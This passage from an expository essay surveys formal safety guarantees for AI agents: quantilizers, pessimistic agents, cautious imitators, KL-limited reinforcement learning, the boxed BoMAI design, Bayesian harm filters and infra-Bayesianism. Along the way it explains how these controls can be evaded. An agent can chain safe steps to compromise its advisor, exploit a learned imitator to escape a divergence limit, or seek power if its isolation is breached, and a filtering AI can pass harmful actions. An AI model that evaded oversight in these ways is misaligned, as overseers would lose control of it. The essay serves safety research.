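However, the model has no real traps, since a long enough horizon can make up for any finite loss. It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is false for a car in fast traffic.

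Other researchers start from a set of states that humans already know to be safe and let the agent expand it. Suppose a drone must keep at least zero metres of clearance from obstacles, its engineers know that clearance changes by at most 2 metres for every metre it flies, and its sensors show at least 3 metres of clearance where it is. Every position within 1.5 metres is then safe, so the drone can fly there, measure again and extend the set. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves by induction that this kind of expansion stays safe, since the initial states are safe and each later state is certified from one that is already certified. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals for the measurements hold, and in that case the agent never enters an unsafe state.

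A state can be safe in itself and still leave the agent with no safe next move. A rover might roll gently into a crater that it can't climb out of. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore also requires that the agent be able to reach each new state and return from it through safe states.

A more general approach lets the agent learn an unknown safety rule while it competes with the best action that obeys the rule. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an algorithm for linear rules that, with high probability, obeys the rule in every round, and its regret over T rounds grows like √T. The paper also shows that some extra regret is unavoidable for harder rules.

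These methods still rely on human knowledge, but they require it at the start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) calls a known safe starting set a common assumption that is not restrictive. That is reasonable for a machine near a stable resting position, because engineers can calculate such a set. But if an agent writes software or advises governments, nobody knows how to define a distance between its actions so that nearby actions cause similar harm. For example, changing one character in a command can delete a database.

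### Is asymptotic optimality the right aim?

Kosoy suggested that humanity has survived mainly because its environment is forgiving. Small groups can rarely ruin everyone, she argued, so history resembles learning in episodes, with each human life as one episode. A reader of her 2018 text objected to her whole approach to traps, replying that people also avoid disasters by thinking ahead. Handling CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took scientific and political knowledge that nobody could have acquired alone in a lifetime, and nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error.

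The reader concluded that asymptotic optimality suits bounded problems but not steering a civilization. For example, an agent might assign a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial. Under posterior sampling, it would act on that belief in 5% of its intervals and, if its beliefs didn't change, would probably start a war within 14 intervals. The reader preferred an agent more like AIXI, with a well-chosen prior and no guarantee for every environment in a broad class.

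Kosoy answered that she used "learning" to mean only that the environment is unknown at first, so the agent can reason in any way. Her guarantees also differ from the kind that Cohen and colleagues criticize. She takes the limit as γ approaches 1, not as time passes, and measures regret from the beginning, so falling into a trap counts in full. In the nuclear example, she expected, but had not proved, that a suitable agent would test the hypothesis in favour of war by keeping the peace. If the hypothesis were true, peace would soon appear to be going badly, so the agent could reject the hypothesis without a war if this didn't happen.

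She also thought a good prior was too weak a foundation, because simple priors can make an agent too fearful to discover its mistakes, much as a dogmatic prior does to AIXI. The first people to experiment with electricity arguably didn't know enough physics to rule out a disaster, and it was good that they went ahead. She argued that if intelligence works only for agents that happen to have the right prior, the theory leaves out part of what intelligence is. The reader replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, but agreed that we still need to explain why any simple prior works so well in our world.

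Kosoy then looked for an assumption under which the world would be learnable. For example, people might always know enough to avoid a danger by the time they meet it. She admitted that this might just be another way of saying that the world is learnable, and the exchange ended without a solution.

Delegation deals with the nuclear example better than Kosoy's reply did. A delegating agent might still sample the hypothesis that favours war, but it would ask the advisor before starting one unless every hypothesis still in play gave the advisor some chance of starting it too. Kosoy and her critic could both accept this use of regret bounds, because here the bounds describe how well an AI learns what people already know. The critic's objection remains strong for choices that nobody understands yet, because the advisor would be guessing too.

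### Can a human be the advisor?

The theorem requires an advisor who never takes an unsafe action, and people make mistakes even in familiar work. An advisor who makes a fatal error once in 10,000 answers has a 55% chance of making at least one in 7,900 answers, the number the table gives for only two hypotheses. An error that the agent survived would also mislead it. All its hypotheses assume a sane advisor, so those in which the action is unsafe assign zero probability to the advisor taking it. Once the advisor has taken it, the agent rejects those hypotheses and may repeat the action without asking.

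The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues weaken more gradually as the mentor becomes less safe, because they compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, the agent's chance approaches at least 90%. Plaut and colleagues advise that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no available mentor is nearly always safe.

The requirement that the advisor avoid traps is harder to meet with new technology. The engineers who introduced CFCs as refrigerants did not know that the gases would damage the ozone layer, so a robot that asked them for advice would have concluded that releasing CFCs was safe. An advanced AI is valuable partly because it can act in areas that people understand poorly, but an advisor is least likely to recognize a trap in those areas. Kosoy's theorem also requires the advisor to sometimes choose the best action,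 so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best design for a reactor if people would never think of it.

In both models, asking is as quick as acting and has no side effects. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if its driver needs five seconds to take over, so the delay from asking may itself be fatal. Designers can partly fix this by making the agent ask earlier, but it must then predict which situations it won't understand. Asking also affects the person who answers, who may approve a request without reading it after approving thousands of routine ones.

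The assumption that worries safety researchers most is that the advisor stays sane while working beside the AI. Kosoy's advisor follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, and it remains sane in every state, including those the agent's actions have brought about. In the mathematics, a long series of safe actions does no harm, because each one leaves the best long-run value intact. But such a series can lead to situations that the advisor would practically never reach alone. If a person chooses each of two safe actions half the time, the chance that they choose a particular one 50 times in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁵, whereas the agent can do so whenever that looks best under its current hypothesis.

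Suppose the 50 actions produce an argument so persuasive that it impairs the advisor's judgement. One could define that state as a trap, since an agent with a misled advisor may lose a great deal. The theorem would then require the advisor to avoid every unsafe step towards it, and so to know beforehand what would mislead them. Pessimistic agents and quantilizers make such unusual situations less likely by keeping an AI's behaviour close to that of a trusted human.

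## Limiting harm by staying close to known behaviour

A designer who doesn't need optimal performance can seek a weaker guarantee that an AI will do little more harm than a trusted person would in its place. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle has a similar aim for an AI that learns its user's goals. Such guarantees often don't require a definition of harm, because a trusted person's usual behaviour already avoids most disasters. However, they limit what the AI can achieve, since the best plan may be one that no person would try.

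### Quantilizers

An AI that maximizes trading profits has no reason to avoid crashing the market. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this example to introduce the quantilizer, a milder agent that MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that people trust, such as the trades human brokers make. It ranks these actions by expected utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. Then it picks one at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

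If P(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. In the exact definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), every action above the cut-off gets P(a)/q, every action below it gets zero, and actions tied at the cut-off share what remains. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the expected harm from action a. Then

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) Σ P(a)h(a).

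The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If brokers cause one disaster per million trades and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most one per 10,000. This holds even if the utility function ranks every disastrous trade at the top. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the best apple by a flawed measure might find the rotten one.

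The proof requires a measure of harm that doesn't subtract benefits elsewhere. Suppose half the brokers' trades each cost bystanders a dollar and the other half each earned them a dollar. The average net harm would be zero, but the quantilizer might choose only harmful trades.

### Why repetition matters

If each trade has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster over 1,000 separately chosen trades is up to 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the brokers themselves. Over 10,000 trades, it is up to 63%.

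Even the 10% figure holds only if the brokers' rate of one in a million applies in every situation the quantilizer reaches. But like an agent that delegates to an advisor, a quantilizer can combine steps that people take individually into a sequence they would almost never follow. Suppose a crash requires five particular trades in a row, each of which a broker would make one time in 100. The probability that a broker makes all five is one in 10 billion. If each trade ranks highest at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is certain to make all five.

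A designer can prevent this by treating the whole series of 1,000 trades as one choice. The brokers' risk over the series is 0.1%, so the quantilizer's is at most 10%, whatever situations arise along the way. But this removes most of the benefit. Suppose the profits on the brokers' trades are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1. The best 1% of single trades beat the average by $2.67, so choosing trade by trade gains about $2,670 over the series. The best 1% of whole series beat the average by only about $84, because good and bad trades mostly cancel out within a series.

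*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit for a similar reason. It argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, harmful or not, and so reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. That seems right for an agent meant to far outperform people, but less so for one that only needs to match a good broker.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. By the 3/n rule, showing that brokers cause at most one disaster per million trades requires records of three million trades without a disaster. No such records exist for a task that nobody has done before.

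### Acting on the worst plausible model

A quantilizer needs to know how people act, but it doesn't have to model the consequences of its actions well. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes the opposite approach, with an agent that is cautious about its own understanding of the world. The agent ranks its world models by how probable they are, given what it has seen. It keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, then follows the policy whose worst-case performance across those models is best.

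Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand decisions to a mentor. To decide when to defer, it draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

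The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a program can recognize from the history within set limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor may. Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c is the relative weight of a world that differs from it only in what happens after E. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

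The proof uses a world that behaves identically to the real one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent can't get evidence against the zero-reward world. If β is high enough, that world stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The dogmatic prior that paralyses AIXI relies on much the same construction, but here the mentor can show the agent which actions earn reward.

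The required caution can be extreme. If the true world has a prior weight of 0.01 and recognizing E adds ten bits to its description, c is about 0.001. To have a 99% chance of not causing E, the agent must then set β to 0.9999999, so its worst case covers all but a ten-millionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter note that watching the mentor first would raise the weight of the true world and so allow a lower β.

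This protection keeps the agent from being the first to do almost anything, good or bad. A first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as a first catastrophe, so a mentor would have to find the cure before the agent could. The protection also no longer covers a kind of event once it has happened, so if a mentor deletes a database by mistake, the agent is no longer prevented from deleting one. Finally, the agent is intractable unless its class of world models is very simple.

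The agent can still outperform its mentor at familiar things. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. Someone watching the choices will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. If β is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%. So an agent can bring a new event close to happening and leave the last step to a person.

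### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

An agent that only copies a person has less reason to push towards such a brink. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

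Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. As long as the true model is in the set, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

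Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner started with about half a million candidate models of the agent's habits. Clients made requests in about 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps, and the learner asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The researchers deliberately included the true model among the candidates, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't test it on a real person.

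The theory also bounds how much more likely a bad event can become. If the learner asks with probability θ, its total probability of taking any action, alone or through the demonstrator, is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. With θ at 1%, a particular sequence of 1,000 actions could become up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. The bound is therefore useful over a long life only if the probability of asking falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of this probability over all time is finite.

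From this, the paper derives a general bound on the probability of any bad event, but the bound is so weak that in practice it covers only things the demonstrator would never do. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, and the learner considers a model if it has at least 1/10,000 of the combined weight of all models at least as probable. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than 1 in 10 to the power of about seven million.

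Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on the prior disappointing, and suggest that observing the demonstrator for a while beforehand would often help. The learner also has no goal beyond imitation, so in the limit it is only as capable as the demonstrator.

### When the anchor is itself an imitation

To get more than imitation from a language model, developers usually train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the resulting agent's own behaviour, of the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the base model's. If the base model gives a course of action a probability of 1 in 22,000, an agent that always follows that course has a divergence of ln 22,000, or about 10 nats (units of natural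 logarithm). For comparison, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Limiting this divergence works well if the base policy is the trusted person, because any action the person would never take makes the divergence infinite. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit can fail when the base policy is a prediction of that person. A good predictor has to allow for uncertainty in new situations, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can take those actions while staying within the limit.

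Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior. For every model of the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. Its program needs only a few extra instructions to recognize the event, specify the reward and search for a good policy. If these add 100 bits, the second model keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight until the event happens, because both have predicted the same behaviour. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 100 bits, or 69 nats, no matter how long it continues. Considering models that past evidence cannot refute helps keep the pessimistic agent safe, but here such a model lets the agent escape the constraint.

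More training data hardly helps. It affects the theorem only because simple events that have not yet happened become harder to find as the imitator sees more human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. When its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of the allowed divergence early on to establish the silence, and continuing it added almost none. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, although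 the same limit allowed less divergence per word. A language model that compared transcripts rated the original model's teaching above the agent's 89% of the time.

Silence is bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and it is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, so the experiment didn't test the whole argument. It did show that a small budget can cause a lasting switch to a simple behaviour that people rarely show. A quantilizer has the same weakness when its base distribution is a learned imitation, because the factor 1/q then multiplies the imitator's expected harm, which may be far higher than the person's.

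Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy instead. It never overestimates the probability of an action as long as the true model is in its set of models, so any agent that stays within a given divergence of it is at least as close to the real person. They summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". However, the imitator may leave the agent with no permissible action, and the agent then has to stop or ask. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues expect at best "decently-superhuman performance" from an agent tied to it.

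### An agent in a sealed room

Another way to limit harm is to remove the agent's reason for gaining power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design for this called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, replies and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get zero reward. The agent's rewards are therefore fixed before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

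The argument depends on the isolation. If a signal could leave the room during an episode, say through a network cable or the operator's phone, the agent might get outside help and use it to change its rewards before the episode ended. Power would then be useful to the agent again. Even with the isolation, the operator could carry a harmful idea out of the room, but the agent would have nothing to gain from this.

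Even a perfect room is not enough, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the room. It might come to believe that its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding, which someone could change after the door opens. This belief would fit all past evidence if nobody had ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalizes world models for the memory they need during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models tends to 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

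Their evidence for the assumption is modest. Among successful game-playing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also applies only eventually, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. This gap is serious because a single early attempt to seize power could be decisive.

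BoMAI learns from a human mentor and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But it is intractable, and it can't pursue any project that outlasts an episode, such as running a laboratory or a company. Its reward also depends on convincing the operator, who may not notice that a persuasive answer is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a related but more practical method, which trains language-model agents without using outcomes beyond a short horizon and relies on human approval for the longer term. In experiments, this method avoided cheating strategies that take several steps.

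### Letting any plausible theory veto an action

A designer can leave the agent unchanged and put a filter between it and the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If every member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the one with the correct theory, whereas a majority vote could overrule that member. The proposed filter therefore refuses an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

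A theory counts as plausible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all theories that weigh at least as much. Bayesian updating can temporarily lower the true theory's weight, but the probability that this weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. So if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory is at least the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action. This result does not require the data to be independent samples.

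This requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight, and the designer also has to know roughly how large that weight is. If it is one in 1,000 and the designer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100,000. A theory with a tiny share of the total weight can then veto an action, and nothing in the theorem limits how many harmless actions the filter refuses. (A hostile hypothesis could exploit the same veto.)

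Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a ten-action bandit problem that imitates a conflict between profit and safety. A reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. When α was close to 0, the filter refused almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler filter that averages the theories' estimates. Because there were 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence required an α below about one in 20,000, which is at the cautious end of the range.

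Risk accumulated over repeated actions here too. Even a filter that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that took that risk on each of an episode's 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block all the programs with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and block nothing else, so any filter that stops every dangerous program will also refuse some harmless actions. A cautious filter can still be useful because it can let through many harmless programs, but the Bayesian harm bound doesn't determine how many.

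### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has since made this kind of filter part of a larger project. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. It could check the actions of a more dangerous AI and reject any that are too likely to cause harm under some plausible reading of the safety rules. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, and the Canadian and German governments have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

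A filter that is itself a powerful AI might deliberately let harmful actions through. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. A separate guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm). The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold.

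Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than an acceptable total. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training objective. The bound is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C limits how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

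The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few Predictors do so by chance. They argue that C is moderate because training has no signal that favours such coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under the stated conditions. But the paper does not measure C or R for any real network. Even if dangerous Predictors are rare before training, training might make them more common, because features that make a network good at prediction might also make it good at deception. The paper allows for such accidental links, which C has to account for.

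The new guardrail also differs from the 2024 veto in using the Predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories. This prevents a single far-fetched theory from blocking everything, but it also means that a true theory with little weight can't block much. Small risks can still add up over many answers, so the theorem sets a separate limit on their total risk.

The developers give up reinforcement learning from real-world results, a major source of current agents' skills. Like Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent, the guardrail relies on inaction being safe. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, hostile inputs, honest mistakes or agents that use the Predictor as a component. It also measures danger by the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form from the prior and the data, so it offers no protection against a hazard those beliefs miss.

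## Handling a world too complex to model: infra-Bayesianism

Most of the guarantees for cautious imitators, pessimistic agents and filters assume that the prior gives the truth positive weight. A designer can arrange this in a bandit problem with 1,024 candidate theories, but not for an agent in the real world, because any theory the agent can work with is simpler than the world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice, for agents in this position.

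### Why the true world is never in the hypothesis class

Learning theorists call a problem nonrealizable when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. This can happen because the agent has limited computing power. It has to plan for each hypothesis, so it can only use hypotheses that take less computation than it has available. Simulating the real world, with its weather, markets and billions of brains, would take far more.

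The world also contains the agent, so an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, and therefore a copy of the model itself. More memory would not solve this, because an agent that could predict its own next action exactly could adopt the policy of doing the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

Other agents cause a similar regress. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, because each agent's prior needs to put at least a grain of weight on what the other will do. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution using reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about agents that consult the same device. But many reflective oracles exist, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the solution works only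 if all the agents use the same one, as if a single designer had coordinated them. That assumption is unrealistic for rival companies' AI systems, or for an AI and a human.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb presents these limits as the main reason for a new theory. A reader objected that a learner need not be able to simulate what it learns about. Suppose a machine labels every network by the same rule, giving either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both numbers are intractable to compute in general, but a learner can identify the rule by submitting a fully connected network of ten nodes and seeing whether the label is 10 or 1. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and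 also contains an exact description of the universe. The example shows that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class, but it doesn't show how to construct a class that contains the real world.

### What goes wrong with Bayesian updating

*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* shows that when the truth is in the model class, a Bayesian predictor with the right prior nearly matches any other predictor, with an extra loss that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. No such result holds in general when the truth is outside the class.

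Gelb illustrates this with a Bayesian who watches coin flips and believes the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the Bayesian assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best prediction possible with a fixed bias.

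Suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, 682 have been tails, so the observer gives tails a probability of 0.67. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, and the observer favours tails for the first 341 of them. The same thing happens in each later run, so someone who always bets on the observer's favourite keeps losing about a third of the bets, however long the flips continue. Someone who bets that each flip will match the last one loses only nine bets in the first 1,023 flips.

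Agents can fail even more badly when the true environment lies outside their hypothesis class. Suppose an agent presses button X or button Y in each round and then sees a digit, 0 or 1. Pressing Y always loses one unit, with no benefit. The agent's hypothesis class contains only environments in which the digits are independent random draws with fixed odds. One possible policy is to press Y for as long as the digits run 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, then press X forever after the first deviation. Random digits break the pattern quickly, so this policy loses only about two units on average, and its regret per round tends to zero in every environment of the class. But if the digits come from a clock that alternates between 0 and 1, the agent presses Y forever and loses one unit every round.

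Adding alternating digits to the class fixes this failure, but the same problem recurs with the next missing pattern, and a designer can't list every pattern in the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy traced such failures to Bayesian agents' complete certainty in the false belief that the world is computationally simple.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, set out their alternative in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent that can't describe the whole world may still describe some of its properties, such as "every second digit is 0". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property. The other digits may follow any rule, even an uncomputable one.

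The distributions in the set have no weights. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. If someone knows only that at most 25 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the matching hypothesis contains every probability of drawing red from 0 to 0.25. The set must also be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Someone who can't rule out either of two distributions also can't rule out that a coin flip decided between them. Mainstream learning theory uses such sets too. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana et al., 2024) infers one from several training datasets, so that its error bounds allow for data that vary with where the model is used.

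For an agent that acts, a hypothesis H is a set of environments, and the value of a policy π is its expected reward in the worst of them:

V(π, H) = min V(π, μ), over all environments μ in H.

The agent can hold many hypotheses of this kind and give them prior weights. It chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of guaranteed values. Its regret against a hypothesis H is the difference between the best value any policy can guarantee under H and the value its own policy guarantees. If this regret tends to zero and the true environment belongs to H, the agent eventually earns at least the best value that can be guaranteed under H. The agent therefore needs only a true and useful partial description of the world.

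Such a hypothesis can be much smaller than the world it covers. For a warehouse, it might include only whether an aisle is clear, rather than the state of every object. It might then give a clear aisle a probability between 0 and 0.1 of becoming blocked in the next minute, depending on details it leaves out. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how a plan made with such a coarse model can come with a performance guarantee for the full environment.

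### A worked example: betting on an uncertain coin

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7. It can bet on heads or tails, which pays 1 if correct and nothing if wrong, or take a guaranteed 0.45. Expected reward is linear in the chance of heads, so the agent only needs to check the two ends of the range.

| Choice | If heads has chance 0.4 | If heads has chance 0.7 | Guaranteed |
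|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bet on tails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take the safe payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Choose the bet by a fair coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The infra-Bayesian agent flips a fair coin to choose its bet, which guarantees it an expected payoff of 0.5. A Bayesian who considers every chance of heads in the range equally likely expects 0.55 from betting on heads, so it makes that bet. If the chance of heads is really 0.4, the Bayesian earns 0.4 on average. Over many bets, a Bayesian could learn a fixed chance, but the infra-Bayesian guarantee also holds if the chance keeps changing within the range.

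The guarantee holds only if nothing that affects the coin can react to the agent's flip. If something could, it might set the chance of heads to 0.4 whenever the agent bets on heads and to 0.7 whenever the agent bets on tails. Random betting would then guarantee only 0.35, and the safe payment would be the best choice. Appel and Kosoy therefore treat a random number generator as part of the environment. The agent makes a definite decision to use it, and the agent's hypotheses must specify how far the result can be trusted.

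The agent learns by finding out which guarantees about the world hold. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that the chance of heads is always at least 0.6. Betting on heads would then guarantee winning at least 60% of the time on average. The agent can bet on heads for a while and continue if it wins about 60% of the time or more. If it wins clearly less often than that, it rejects the second hypothesis and returns to random betting. It doesn't need to estimate the exact chance of heads to do this.

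The same method works against an opponent who can't be modelled. In another of Gelb's examples, a very good predictor knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and picks which one to ask. A player who answers correctly wins $1.10 and otherwise loses $1. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian who thinks the choice of question is unrelated to his mistakes expects to gain five cents and plays. But the predictor asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only when he is right about both, which has a 25% chance. He loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian player whose hypothesis leaves the predictor's choice open finds that every bet has a negative guaranteed value, and refuses to play.

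### How close a hypothesis has to come

The example of the agent with two buttons shows how much protection a partial hypothesis gives. Suppose the agent now loses ten units for each digit 1, and the digit is 1 exactly when the round number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1). About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so the agent loses an average of 6.08 units per round to the digits whatever it does. A foolish policy that presses Y whenever it sees this pattern loses 7.08 units per round.

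Suppose the agent has a true but incomplete hypothesis: the digit is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9, and could be either 0 or 1 in the others. In the worst case, two thirds of the digits are 1, so an agent that always presses X loses at most 6.67 units per round. The foolish policy can lose more than that, so a low-regret agent can't follow it. But if the hypothesis covers only the rounds divisible by 4, the worst-case loss from always pressing X rises to 7.5 units per round. The foolish policy loses no more than that, so the regret bound allows it.

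The bound rules out a mistake only if the hypotheses describe the world with an error smaller than the loss from that mistake. One of Kosoy's former MATS scholars, a mathematician who had spent over three months on the theory, made this a central criticism in early 2023. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it can't model. If the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, it is better off than the worst case under its hypotheses, so it could touch the stove and still do no worse than the guarantee.

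Kosoy replied that low regret doesn't require avoiding the stove, but that a natural algorithm would avoid it anyway. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it touches the stove only if touching helps under some plausible hypothesis. She also suspected that some touching is unavoidable, since an agent with a rich prior can never be certain that touching has no hidden benefit. The critic accepted that agents must explore but still found it strange that unrelated good luck should cancel a guarantee.

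The critic also considered adding hypotheses that cap the average harm from everything outside the model. Any such cap must specify an averaging period. A cap over every 100 rounds fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and an agent can't test a cap over its whole lifetime until much of that lifetime is over. The criticism is serious for safety because a designer often wants to rule out a particular act, while an infra-Bayesian bound limits only total loss.

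### Updating without abandoning the plan

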